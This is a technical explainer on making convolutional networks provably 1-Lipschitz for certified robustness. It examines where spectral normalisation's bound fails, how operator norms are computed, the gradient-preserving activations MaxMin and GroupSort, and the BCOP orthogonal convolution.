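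Spectral normalisation rescales all the singular values of a weight matrix W by the same factor and fixes only the largest. Weight normalisation, an older method, scales each row of W to length 1, which fixes the sum of the squared singular values. The layer can then stretch an input the most when one singular value accounts for the whole sum, but such a layer responds to only one feature. Miyato and colleagues found singular values concentrated in this way in the first five layers of discriminators trained with weight normalisation or weight clipping. The values were more evenly spread with spectral normalisation.

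Spectral normalisation worked well for GANs. On CIFAR-10, with the same plain architecture, it reached an Inception score of 7.42, against 6.68 for WGAN-GP and 6.41 for weight clipping. On STL-10, a more varied set of photographs, WGAN-GP scored slightly higher, 8.42 against 8.28, but it failed at high learning rates where spectral normalisation still worked.

### Which norm the method divides by

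For spectral normalisation, Miyato and colleagues state that they used a weight matrix of size output channels × (input channels × kernel area). PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, did the same in a version of its code that ssnl (2018) posted under the title *Spectral Normalization*. According to the documentation in that code, the function reshapes any weight tensor with more than two dimensions into a matrix before running power iteration, for one round by default. Brau and colleagues mistakenly describe the method as estimating the largest singular value of the convolution operator.

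The description by Brau and colleagues does fit a variant from *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018). This variant runs the convolution to multiply by the operator's matrix, and the transposed convolution to multiply by its transpose, so it never has to write out the huge matrix. Both use the layer's actual stride and padding. Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions, and padding surrounds the image so that the filter can also sit at the border. *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (2020) calls the original method "popular" and this variant "strict".

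Miyato and colleagues knew that the two norms differ. In a footnote, they write that the norm depends on stride and padding, and that "the answer will only differ by some predefined K". But the factor also depends on the weights, so it is not fixed even for a given stride and padding. A fixed factor would do no harm in a GAN, because it would only change the length of the gradients.

### How much larger the operator's norm can be

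Take a k by k kernel with stride 1 and an image at least k pixels wide and high. Write R for the reshaped kernel and C for the convolution operator. At each position p, the convolution collects the input values under the filter into a list x_p, called a patch, and outputs R x_p. Summing over all positions gives

‖Cx‖² = Σ ‖R x_p‖² ≤ ‖R‖² Σ ‖x_p‖² ≤ k² ‖R‖² ‖x‖².

The last step holds because each input value appears in at most k² overlapping patches, one for each position under the filter. The squared lengths of the patches therefore sum to at most k² times the squared length of the image. Taking square roots shows that the norm of C is at most k times the norm of R.

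For a lower bound, choose a position whose patch lies wholly inside the image. Consider only images that are zero outside this patch, and only the outputs at this position. On these, the operator acts exactly as R does, so R is a submatrix of C. A matrix stretches some vector at least as much as any of its submatrices can, and therefore

‖R‖ ≤ ‖C‖ ≤ k ‖R‖.

In *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021) prove the upper bound by counting duplicated values in the same way. They also extend it to a stride of s, where the factor k becomes k/s rounded up. For example, a 4 by 4 kernel with stride 2 has a factor of 2.

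*Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (2024) omits the factor k when it cites Tsuzuku and colleagues for the claim that the reshaped kernel's norm is an upper bound on the convolution's norm. The kernel's norm is a lower bound, and becomes an upper bound only when multiplied by k. The error matters less in that paper than it would in a certificate, because the regulariser is meant to help networks keep learning.

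The table shows four one-channel 3 by 3 kernels on a 32 by 32 image with circular padding, which continues the image from the opposite edge. Each reshaped kernel is a single row of nine numbers, so its spectral norm is the Euclidean length of that row. All four have norm 1, so spectral normalisation would leave them unchanged.

| Weights in the kernel | Norm of reshaped kernel | Norm of operator | An image stretched by that factor |
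|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the centre, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 | Any image |
| −0.71 left of the centre, 0.71 right of it, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1.41 | Vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels |
| 1/3 everywhere | 1 | 3 | A constant image |
| 1/3 everywhere, with alternating signs | 1 | 3 | A checkerboard |

### Ten averaging layers

With the third kernel, the error compounds quickly across layers. On a constant image with value a, the kernel adds up nine copies of a/3, so the output is a constant image with value 3a. If a is positive, a ReLU leaves this output unchanged, and the next layer triples it again. Ten such layers multiply the image by 3 to the power 10, or 59,049.

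The same holds for the difference between two positive constant images, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 59,049. By the product rule, it is also at most 59,049. Miyato and colleagues' argument would give this network a bound of 1.

The example also works with zero padding, which most networks use. Zero padding lowers the outputs at the border, but on a 32 by 32 image this reduces the averaging kernel's operator norm only from 3 to 2.98, and ten layers still stretch some images by a factor of about 55,600.

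The gap also appears in trained networks, even though none consists entirely of averaging kernels. *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* tracks the ratio of the two norms throughout GAN training, and the operator's norm was usually strictly larger in every architecture. In some cases the measured ratio exceeded the theoretical maximum, which is impossible for the true norms. The paper attributes this to errors in power iteration.

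Serrurier and colleagues point out that normalising the kernel alone does not make a convolution 1-Lipschitz, so they also divide by a correction factor. Dividing by the kernel width k would be safe, but they use a smaller factor because, with zero padding, values near the image border enter fewer patches. For a 3 by 3 kernel, a corner value enters four patches instead of nine. Their factor is the square root of the average number of patches per value, which is 2.94 for a 32 by 32 image. They acknowledge that this does not give a strict bound, but report that it works very well in practice.

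The averaging kernel is a counterexample, since its norm of 2.98 is greater than 2.94. Dividing by 2.94 leaves the layer with a norm of about 1.015, and ten such layers in sequence have a Lipschitz constant of about 1.16. This excess hardly matters for training, but any certificate computed with a constant of 1 would overstate its radius by 16%.

### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

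The second departure from the argument would remain even if W were the whole linear map. The spectral norm is the maximum of uᵀWv over all vectors u and v of length 1, so an estimate from one such pair is either exact or too low. If it is too low, dividing W by it leaves a norm above 1.

Suppose W is a 2 by 2 diagonal matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, and the stored vector is u = (0.1, 0.995), which points almost entirely along the weaker direction. Step 1 gives v = (0.111, 0.994). Multiplying v by W gives (0.111, 0.894), whose length, 0.901, is the estimate of W's norm. The true norm is 1, so the normalised matrix has norm 1/0.901, or about 1.11.

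More rounds reduce the error, but slowly at first. The normalised matrix still has norm 1.10 after five rounds and 1.07 after ten, and after twenty its norm exceeds 1 by about 0.2%. The speed depends on the ratio of the two largest singular values. If they are very close, the vector takes a long time to turn towards the strongest direction, but the error is small because the matrix stretches the weaker direction almost as much. A vector that starts exactly perpendicular to the strongest direction would never turn towards it, but a random start has probability zero of being exactly perpendicular.

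In practice the stored vector keeps the error small. Miyato and colleagues measured the norms of all seven convolutional layers of their plain discriminator during training on CIFAR-10. The norms mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05, although those of the sixth and seventh layers were off by more than 0.1 early on before settling near 1. This is good evidence that one round per update tracks the norm of the matrix being normalised. The measurements presumably don't cover the norms of the convolution operators, because the paper defines a convolutional layer's spectral norm as that of its reshaped kernel.

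Even so, an estimate that is nearly always good is not a bound. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) applies power iteration to the convolution operator itself, which avoids the first gap. It divides the kernel by the estimate whenever the estimate exceeds 1, after adding a safety term of 0.000001. It then claims that this keeps the operator's norm at or below 1, both for an exact calculation and for an estimate from five rounds. The claim holds for the exact calculation with circular padding. It doesn't hold for five rounds. If the two singular values are 2 and 1.8, the start used above gives an estimate of 1.81 after five rounds, and the norm after division is 1.10. The safety term is far too small to make up the difference. (A certifier that relies on such an estimate can certify predictions that an attacker can change.)

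### Layers outside the argument

The bound of 1 requires every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but spectral normalisation controls only the layers with weight matrices. Many networks also contain other components that can increase the distance between inputs.

| Component | Largest possible stretch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Residual block, x + φ(x) | 1 + the constant of φ | 10, if φ has two 3 by 3 convolutions that each reach the factor of 3 |
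| Global sum pooling over s positions | √s | 8, for feature maps of 8 by 8 |
| Max pooling with overlapping windows | Window width divided by stride, rounded up | 2, for 3 by 3 windows with stride 2 |
| Batch normalisation after training | Largest multiplier of any channel | 10, for a channel with variance 0.01 and a learned scale of 1 |
| Last layer without normalisation | Its spectral norm | Any value |

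Some of these components appear in the discriminators that made spectral normalisation popular. For CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues also trained a residual discriminator with four residual blocks, followed by global sum pooling, which adds up the values in each feature map. Two of the blocks halve the width and height, so the pooling layer sums over 8 by 8 = 64 positions. If all 64 values rise by d, the input moves by 8d in l2 norm and the sum moves by 64d, which is 8 times as far. Averaging instead would divide the sum by 64 and give a Lipschitz constant of 1/8.

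Max pooling takes the largest value in each window. Serrurier and colleagues give it a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is correct if the windows don't overlap. With 3 by 3 windows and stride 2, one pixel can be the largest value in four windows. Raising that pixel by d then raises four outputs by d, so the output moves by 2d in the l2 norm.

Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean, divides by the channel's standard deviation, and multiplies by a learned scale. After training, the means and standard deviations are fixed, so the layer multiplies each channel by a constant, which is large for a channel that varies little. Miyato and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the residual blocks of their discriminators. When they tested it as a rival method, they left out the learned scale so that the layer would not "overtly" violate the Lipschitz condition, but dividing by the standard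 deviation can still violate it.

They also describe a version of spectral normalisation with a trainable scale for each layer, which improved their GANs. Its nominal Lipschitz bound is the product of those scales, and training can increase them.

There are two ways to normalise the last layer of a classifier. Dividing the whole weight matrix by its spectral norm gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. Serrurier and colleagues instead normalise the weights of each class score separately, so that each score has constant 1. The vector of ten scores can then have a constant of up to √10, or 3.16, because all ten could respond to the same direction. The formula margin/√2 is therefore not valid for their network. They use half the margin, which is valid because a perturbation can change each score by at most its own length, and so can shrink the gap between two scores by at most twice that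 length.

### The bound that remains

Spectral normalisation alone doesn't guarantee that a convolutional network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A given trained network may still meet that bound, since the product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the network's true constant. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues reasonably list the method among the practical approximations to a 1-Lipschitz constraint.

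After training, one can still calculate a valid Lipschitz bound, as for any ordinary convolutional network. Spectral normalisation helps limit this bound by keeping the norm of each reshaped kernel near 1, whereas a gradient penalty does not constrain these norms. To calculate the bound, one freezes the weights and computes the exact spectral norm of each reshaped kernel, which takes little time for a 128 by 576 matrix. One then multiplies each norm by k/s rounded up, includes the constants of any pooling layers and residual sums, and takes the product along the chain. Tighter bounds on the operator's norm also exist, and *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) gives one that doesn't depend on the size of the image.

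The plain discriminator of Miyato and colleagues has four 3 by 3 convolutions with stride 1, three 4 by 4 convolutions with stride 2, and one fully connected layer. If every normalised matrix had a norm of exactly 1, the proven Lipschitz bound would be 3⁴ × 2³ = 648. If power iteration left all eight norms at 1.05, the bound would rise to about 957. In this network, then, reshaping the kernel raises the bound far more than imprecise power iteration does.

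One could also divide each kernel by k times its norm during training, which would make the nominal bound of 1 valid. But a 3×3 kernel with a single 1 in the centre, whose true norm is 1, would then shrink its input to a third. As Li and colleagues note, such a conservative bound biases the network towards convolutions with low Lipschitz constants and limits what it can express.

For certification, a valid bound is useful only if it is small. Suppose a classifier has a bound of 59,049, like the ten averaging layers, and classifies an image with a margin of 10. The certified radius is

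10 / (1.414 × 59,049) ≈ 0.00012.

The smallest possible change to an ordinary digital image alters one colour value by one step, which moves the image by 1/255, or about 0.004. The certified radius is smaller than this, so the certificate covers no other image in that format. To certify the usual radius of 36/255, the network would need a margin of about 11,800.

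## Why is it not enough to divide each convolution by its true norm?

Dividing each kernel by the spectral norm of its full convolution operator, rather than by that of the reshaped kernel, makes every convolution 1-Lipschitz. If the activations are also 1-Lipschitz, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by the product rule. This proof requires the exact norm or a slight overestimate, which several methods now provide. But the network's certificates are smaller than they could be, because the division fixes only the largest singular value of each layer. The others can stay well below 1, so layers can shrink differences between inputs, and this shrinkage compounds with depth.

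### How to compute the operator's norm

With circular padding, a convolution turns each wave into a multiple of the same wave. Any n by n image is a sum of n² such waves, all perpendicular to one another. For a one-channel kernel, the singular values of the operator are therefore the sizes of the n² multipliers. The kernel with 1/3 in all nine places, for example, multiplies a wave by

(1 + 2 cos a)(1 + 2 cos b) / 3,

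where a and b are the angles by which the wave advances from one pixel to the next, horizontally and vertically. A constant image has a = b = 0 and a multiplier of 3. A checkerboard has a = b = π and a multiplier of 1/3.

With several channels, each multiplier becomes a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The operator's norm is the largest spectral norm among these n² matrices. For 64 input channels, 128 output channels and a 32 by 32 image, we can compute it from 1,024 matrices of size 128 by 64 instead of one matrix of size 131,072 by 65,536.

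Sedghi, Gupta and Long used this structure to compute all the singular values exactly, but their method is slow. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) reports that applying it once to the convolutions of a ResNet18 took 185 seconds.

Gouk and colleagues ran power iteration on the operator itself, which works with any padding but approaches the norm from below. Li and colleagues used ten rounds per update, and a training step took 0.113 seconds, compared with 0.041 seconds for an unconstrained network. Ten rounds may not be enough for an accurate estimate. On random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices, Delattre and colleagues found that power iteration took more than 2,000 rounds to converge fully, and up to 5,000 in some runs.

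They proposed Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. For a matrix G, it works as follows:

1. Replace G by G\*G, the product of its conjugate transpose and itself. This squares every singular value.
2. Repeat the first step until there have been t squarings.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values.
4. Take the 2ᵗ-th root, which undoes the squarings.

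If the original singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the result is (σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), where p = 2^(t+1). This is at least σ₁, because the sum includes σ₁ᵖ and no term is negative. As p grows, the largest term dominates the sum and the result converges to σ₁.

For singular values of 1 and 0.9, the Frobenius norm alone gives 1.345. One squaring brings the estimate to 1.134, two to 1.046, four to 1.001 and five to 1.00002. Power iteration on the same values, from the poor start used earlier, was still about 0.2% too low after twenty rounds. On the random matrices, Gram iteration always converged in fewer than 15 steps. (In practice, the algorithm also rescales the matrix at each step to avoid overflow and reverses the rescaling at the end. Without that reversal the result would not be a bound.)

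For a convolution, Delattre and colleagues apply these steps to all n² Fourier matrices at once and take the largest result. This took 0.039 seconds for the same ResNet18. However, the method needs a lot of memory because it stores all the matrices, and Grishina and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to train with it.

### Zero padding and the tensor norm

The norm computed with circular padding can be lower than the convolution's true norm with zero padding. For example, on a signal of three numbers, convolution with the kernel (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3) has norm 1 with circular padding but 1.28 with zero padding.

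Computing the circular norm for a slightly larger image avoids the problem. If a 33 by 33 image has zeros in its last row and column, a circular 3 by 3 convolution gives the same output on the remaining 32 by 32 pixels as a zero-padded one. The zero-padded operator is therefore a submatrix of the circular one, and the circular norm at size 33 is a valid upper bound on its norm.

*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) offers two other solutions. One applies Gram iteration to the kernel by convolving it with itself at each step. This gives an upper bound for zero padding without Fourier matrices, but the kernel nearly doubles in width each time, from 3 to 5, 9 and 17.

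The other multiplies the circular bound by a correction factor. The published factor appears to be slightly too small, because the theorem uses the ratio of kernel size to image size where the lemma in its proof requires twice that ratio. For a 3 by 3 kernel, a 224 by 224 image and four squarings, the factor should be about 1.011 instead of 1.005, and a certificate needs the larger value.

Grishina and colleagues avoid any dependence on the image. They treat the kernel K as a four-way array, indexed by output channel, input channel, row and column. Its tensor norm ‖K‖σ is the largest size that the sum

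Σ K[o, i, a, b] · p(o) · q(i) · r(a) · s(b)

can reach when p, q, r and s are complex vectors of length 1. For a kernel of height h and width w, and with C for the convolution operator, they prove that

‖K‖σ ≤ ‖C‖ ≤ √(hw) ‖K‖σ.

The upper bound follows from the Fourier picture. The small matrix for each frequency combines the kernel's entries with a vertical wave of h numbers and a horizontal wave of w numbers. Each number has absolute value 1, so the waves have lengths √h and √w. Dividing each wave by its length gives a permitted choice of r or s, and multiplying by √(hw) undoes the division. The argument works for any padding. The bound is at least as tight as the one from the reshaped kernel, because ‖K‖σ never exceeds the norm of any matrix made by rearranging K.

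The tensor bound was between 1% and 43% too high on the 3 by 3 convolutions of a trained ResNet18, and 82% too high on the 7 by 7 first layer. Using the bound as a penalty raised the training time per epoch only from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds.

However, ‖K‖σ has to be found by an iterative search, which returns too low a value if it stops early or at a local maximum below the global one. The product with √(hw) may then fall below the true norm. Grishina and colleagues recommend several restarts when no good starting point is available, which makes this error less likely but does not rule it out. An older bound, which multiplies √(hw) by the smallest norm among four rearrangements of the kernel, has the same weakness if those norms are estimated by power iteration. For one layer of ResNet18, Delattre and colleagues obtained 2.03 from that bound, below the reference norm of 2.05.

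| Method | Error | Padding | Cost as the image grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values of the Fourier matrices | None | Circular | One decomposition per pixel position |
| Power iteration on the operator | Too low | Any | Two full-size convolutions per round |
| Gram iteration on the Fourier matrices | Too high | Circular | One matrix product per pixel position and step |
| Gram iteration on the kernel | Too high | Zero | Constant, but the kernel grows at each step |
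| Tensor norm | Too high, if the search finds the maximum | Any | Constant |

### What the division leaves behind

Dividing each convolution by its true norm makes the network of ten averaging layers provably 1-Lipschitz but almost insensitive to fine detail. Each layer has a true norm of 3 with circular padding, so the division makes every kernel entry 1/9 and gives the layer a constant of exactly 1. A uniform grey image passes through unchanged, but a faint checkerboard on the grey background shrinks to a ninth of its strength at every layer. After ten layers, it is about 3.5 billion times weaker.

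A much milder loss per layer also compounds over many layers. If each of 20 layers scales some direction by 0.8, a difference between two images along that direction keeps 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of its length.

This limits the certified radius. Suppose two images of different classes are 10 apart and differ only along such a direction, so their score vectors are only 0.115 apart. To classify both correctly, the network has to reverse the gap between the two classes' scores from one image to the other. That gap can change by at most √2 × 0.115 = 0.163, so the two margins add up to at most 0.163. At least one image therefore has a margin of 0.082 or less and a certified radius of at most 0.058, well below the usual 0.141. If the layers had preserved the full distance, the margins could have added up to 14.1.

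The true Lipschitz constant of such a network may be far below 1, but the certificate has to use the proven bound of 1.

The same shrinkage affects training. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's transposed Jacobian, which has the same singular values as the Jacobian. A 1-Lipschitz layer can therefore shorten the gradient but never lengthen it. According to Li and colleagues, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) identified this gradient norm attenuation as the main obstacle to building networks from 1-Lipschitz layers. Some optimisers, including the one Li and colleagues used, rescale short gradients so training can continue, but they do not restore the network's lost slope.

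The remedy is gradient norm preservation. A layer has this property if its Jacobian J satisfies

‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖ for every vector g.

For a layer with as many outputs as inputs, this means J is orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1. A layer with more outputs than inputs cannot have this property, because Jᵀ maps some nonzero vectors to zero. In the networks of Li and colleagues, usually only the first layer increases the dimension.

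If every layer preserves the gradient norm, so does the whole network. The difference between two scores then has a gradient of norm exactly √2 wherever the network is differentiable, because the transposed Jacobian Jᵀ preserves the length of the vector with entries 1 and −1, which is √2. The certificate is calculated as if an attacker could reduce the margin at this rate. If the network shrinks this gradient, the real rate is lower, and the certificate is too cautious by the difference.

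### Why ReLU stands in the way

Orthogonal linear maps alone don't keep gradients from shrinking, because ReLU also shortens them. It passes the gradient through active units and blocks it at inactive ones. Anil and colleagues showed that, as a result, a plain stack of ReLU layers whose linear maps all have norm at most 1 cannot compute the absolute value function |x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

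Suppose a ReLU network whose linear maps all have norm at most 1 has a single output, and the gradient of that output has length 1 at almost every input. The last linear map is a dot product with some vector w of length at most 1. Backpropagation through the last ReLU layer keeps the entries of w that belong to active units and sets the rest to zero, so the gradient can keep length 1 only if every unit with a nonzero weight is active at almost every input. ReLU does not change the value of an active unit, so this layer can be deleted without changing the output. The last two linear maps then merge into one, again with norm at most 1, and the same argument removes each earlier ReLU layer. The network therefore computes a linear function plus a constant, so it cannot compute |x|.

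Without the norm constraint, two ReLU units can compute |x|, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first linear map sends x to the pair (x, −x) and has norm √2. The second adds the two ReLU outputs and also has norm √2. Dividing each map by its norm gives a network that computes |x|/2, with half the slope that a 1-Lipschitz function may have.

### GroupSort, MaxMin and Householder activations

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so at almost every input the Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal. The activation is still nonlinear because the permutation depends on the input.

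MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. It turns a pair (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)), and Li and colleagues chose it because it worked best in their networks. With MaxMin, a network can compute |x| exactly using linear maps of norm 1. The first map sends x to (x/√2, −x/√2), and MaxMin turns this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last map subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2 to give |x|. Both maps have norm 1.

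Householder activations, which Singla, Singla and Feizi proposed, generalise MaxMin. They use a vector v of length 1, which the network can learn, and treat a group of values z as follows:

- if vᵀz is positive, leave z unchanged;
- otherwise, replace z by z − 2(vᵀz)v, its mirror image in the plane perpendicular to v.

Both cases preserve length, and they agree where vᵀz = 0, so the function is continuous. If v is (1, −1)/√2, the mirror image of (a, b) is (b, a), and the activation is MaxMin, which swaps the two values whenever a is smaller than b.

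### Singular values after training

Li and colleagues compared the singular values of one convolution, the second layer of their larger network, before and after training. They plotted four methods:

| Method | Singular values of the layer |
|---|---|
| Division by the operator's norm | Training pushed many towards 0 |
| Reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation | Training pushed many towards 0 |
| Singular value clipping | Most started near 0.5, and some rose towards 1 |
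| Orthogonal convolution | All stayed at 1 |

Reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation sets all the singular values of the reshaped kernel to 1, then divides the kernel by its width k so that the operator's norm is at most 1. This leaves many of the operator's singular values small. With stride 1 and circular padding, each weight appears n² times in the operator, so the sum of the operator's squared singular values is n² times the sum of the squared weights. With equally many input and output channels, the mean of the squared singular values is exactly 1/k², or 1/9 for a 3 by 3 kernel, whatever weights the training finds. At most one singular value in nine can therefore equal 1, and that proportion is reached only if all the others are 0.

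Dividing by the operator's norm imposes no such limit, since an orthogonal convolution already has norm 1 and the division leaves it unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute the small values to how the division interacts with gradient steps. For example, if neither x nor y can exceed 1, 2x + y is largest at x = y = 1. If each update adds 0.2 to x and 0.1 to y and then divides both by the larger, the pair moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0.92) and eventually towards (1, 0.5). Clipping each value at 1 instead would keep the pair at (1, 1).

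This explanation is less certain than the histograms. In their experiments, Li and colleagues divided by the norm during the forward pass and let the gradient flow through the division. In the toy problem, the quantity to maximise then becomes 2 + y/x while x is larger than y, and gradient steps raise y until it equals x. So the toy problem does not explain why their training produced small singular values. A simpler possibility is that large singular values reduce the loss only in the few directions that help to separate the training images.

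They estimated Wasserstein distances to show how much slope each design loses. They froze a trained GAN and trained separate 1-Lipschitz critics to tell its images from real ones in STL-10. Apart from sampling error, a 1-Lipschitz critic can only underestimate the distance, so a higher estimate means the critic makes better use of the slope it is allowed.

| Convolutions | With ReLU | With MaxMin |
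|---|---|---|
| Division by the operator's norm | 7.06 | 7.39 |
| Reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation | 7.82 | 8.95 |
| Orthogonal | 8.28 | 9.91 |

Changing only the activation or only the convolutions gave part of the gain, and the one critic that preserved the gradient norm throughout gave the highest estimate. The estimate in the first row may even be too high, because ten rounds of power iteration can leave the Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. These critics had only five convolutions, so the experiment doesn't measure how fast the loss grows in deeper networks.

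### Does every singular value have to be 1?

In 2023, Delattre and colleagues doubted that orthogonality is worth its restrictions. They wrote that controlling only the largest singular value should make a layer more expressive, because the rest of the spectrum can then carry information. This is somewhat plausible, since a square orthogonal layer cannot suppress noise or irrelevant detail. But they presented it as a belief and left the comparison with orthogonal layers to later work. Their tests measured the ordinary accuracy of regularised residual networks, which is weak evidence about certified robustness.

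In 2024, Delattre and colleagues proposed dividing each column of the weight matrix by its own factor, instead of dividing the whole matrix by its norm. If a matrix has two perpendicular columns of lengths 2 and 1, spectral normalisation leaves singular values of 1 and 0.5, while this rescaling makes both equal to 1. When the columns are not perpendicular, the factors have to be larger to keep the norm at or below 1, and some singular values stay below 1.

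A stronger case against strict orthogonality comes from residual networks. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2.

Unlike an ordinary residual block, such a layer always has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. The Jacobian is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between 1 − τ and 1, where 1 − τ is at least −1. It preserves the length of vectors that W maps to zero and may shrink others.

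Murari and colleagues prove that networks of such layers can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a compact (closed and bounded) set to any accuracy, if width and depth are unlimited. The proof uses a theorem of Anil and colleagues, which places two conditions on a family of 1-Lipschitz functions. The family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, and for any two points and any values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take there, some member must take those values. One can then choose members that match the target function at pairs of points and combine them by maxima and minima until the error is small everywhere on the set.

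The argument about |x| applies only to plain stacks of layers, so this result doesn't contradict it. With one unit, W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the residual layer computes x + 2 ReLU(−x), which is exactly |x|. More generally, if W is a single row of norm 1, b is 0 and τ is 2, the layer is a Householder activation. Murari and colleagues use such a reflection to take the maximum of two functions. Their result shows that not every layer of a network needs to be orthogonal, but the crucial step in the proof still preserves the gradient norm.

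The theorem also sets no limit on the norm of the first linear map and excludes any network that is not 1-Lipschitz overall. Murari and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the networks hard to implement, so they prove a second version in which linear maps with limited norms sit between the residual layers. Every layer then satisfies a simple norm constraint, and a fixed width is enough.

The constraint on each layer, rather than ReLU itself, limits a plain network. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves that ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function while keeping the whole network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. But the layers of such a network need not have small norms, so multiplying the norms may give a useless bound even though the network is 1-Lipschitz.

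A classifier with many classes needs a vector of scores. Murari and colleagues state that their first result extends to vector-valued functions, but Brau and colleagues, who cite their paper, describe that case as unknown. Brau and colleagues also caution that the corresponding theorem for GroupSort networks holds for a different norm, the largest change in any single input value, and does not carry over directly to l2. Even where the theorems apply, they prove only that a suitable network exists, and gradient descent may still converge to one whose slope is far below 1.

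## How is a convolutional network built to be provably 1-Lipschitz?

Most provably 1-Lipschitz layers use a parameterisation, a fixed formula that turns unconstrained parameters into weights that satisfy the bound. An ordinary optimiser can train these parameters because gradients pass back through the formula, and the bound holds at every step of training. The alternative is an optimiser that moves only among orthogonal weights, but Brau and colleagues know of no such method that acts directly on a convolution kernel.

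### Why the reshaped kernel is the wrong matrix

Making an ordinary matrix orthogonal is routine. Björck's iteration repeatedly replaces A by

A (I + ½(I − AᵀA)),

which turns each singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999 in four steps. It is tempting to apply this to the reshaped kernel and call the convolution orthogonal.

If the reshaped kernel has perpendicular rows of length 1, each filter has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other filters at the same position. But the convolution operator has a row for every filter at every position, and neighbouring positions share input pixels. For the operator to be orthogonal, each filter must also be perpendicular to shifted copies of itself and of the others. The 3×3 averaging kernel, whose entries are all 1/3, does not meet this condition, although Björck's iteration would leave its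 reshaped kernel unchanged. Moving the filter one pixel to the right leaves six shared pixels, so the two rows have a dot product of 6 × 1/9 = 2/3 rather than 0.

Dividing the kernel by its width restores the Lipschitz bound but leaves many singular values small. The approach is exact only if the stride equals the kernel width, because the patches then don't overlap.

*LipSSD* (2026), a 1-Lipschitz object detector, still orthogonalises the reshaped kernels of all its standard convolutions, then divides each by a factor that makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. The paper's stated aim is to keep all the singular values close to 1. If the factor is the usual fixed one, near the kernel width, the squared singular values of a 3 by 3 layer with stride 1 and equal numbers of input and output channels average only about 1/9, so they can't all be close to 1.

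### BCOP: large kernels from small ones

Li and colleagues avoid the problem with Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP), which composes very small convolutions whose orthogonality is easy to see.

Its building block is a symmetric projector, a matrix P with P = P² = Pᵀ. Multiplying by P keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and removes the rest, while I − P keeps the rest. Take a one-dimensional signal whose pixels are vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with one entry per channel. The kernel [P, I − P] has width 2 and computes

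P vᵢ + (I − P) vᵢ₊₁

at position i. The two terms are perpendicular, so the squared length of their sum is ‖P vᵢ‖² + ‖(I − P) vᵢ₊₁‖². With circular padding, adding this up over all positions counts both parts of every pixel exactly once. The total is the squared length of the input, so the convolution preserves length. If P projects onto the first of two channels, the layer leaves that channel in place and shifts the other by one pixel. Other projectors do the same to mixtures of channels.

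A composition of orthogonal convolutions is orthogonal, and it is also a single convolution with a wider kernel. For a k by k kernel, BCOP composes k − 1 vertical pairs, k − 1 horizontal pairs and one orthogonal matrix H that mixes the channels at each pixel. For a 3 by 3 kernel, this gives

H □ [P₁; I − P₁] □ [Q₁, I − Q₁] □ [P₂; I − P₂] □ [Q₂, I − Q₂],

where a semicolon stacks the two entries vertically and □ is convolution with matrix products in place of products of numbers. To obtain a projector for n channels, BCOP takes a free n by n/2 matrix, applies 20 Björck steps to get a matrix R with perpendicular columns of length 1, and sets P = RRᵀ. This is a projector because RᵀR = I, so RRᵀRRᵀ = RRᵀ.

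Orthogonal kernels are difficult to train by gradient descent because they form disconnected regions, and the optimiser stays in the region where it started. With a single channel, a kernel (a, b) of width 2 is orthogonal only if a² + b² = 1 and ab = 0. The solutions are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no continuous path of orthogonal kernels connects any two of them. With more channels, each solution becomes a connected region, but the regions stay separate because the rank of a projector is a whole number and can't change gradually. Li and colleagues prove that one-dimensional orthogonal kernels of width K with n channels form 2(K − 1)n + 2 such regions. For 2 by 2 kernels there are at least 2(n + 1)², which is 8,450 for 64 channels.

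BCOP therefore fixes the rank of every projector at half the number of channels and uses extra channels to compensate for this restriction. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting region for 2n channels contains a copy of every convolution that their formula can produce for n channels, whatever the ranks. Doubling the channels quadruples the number of parameters, though, and the formula doesn't produce every two-dimensional orthogonal convolution. Li and colleagues found one that it misses and left open whether a simple change would let it produce them all.

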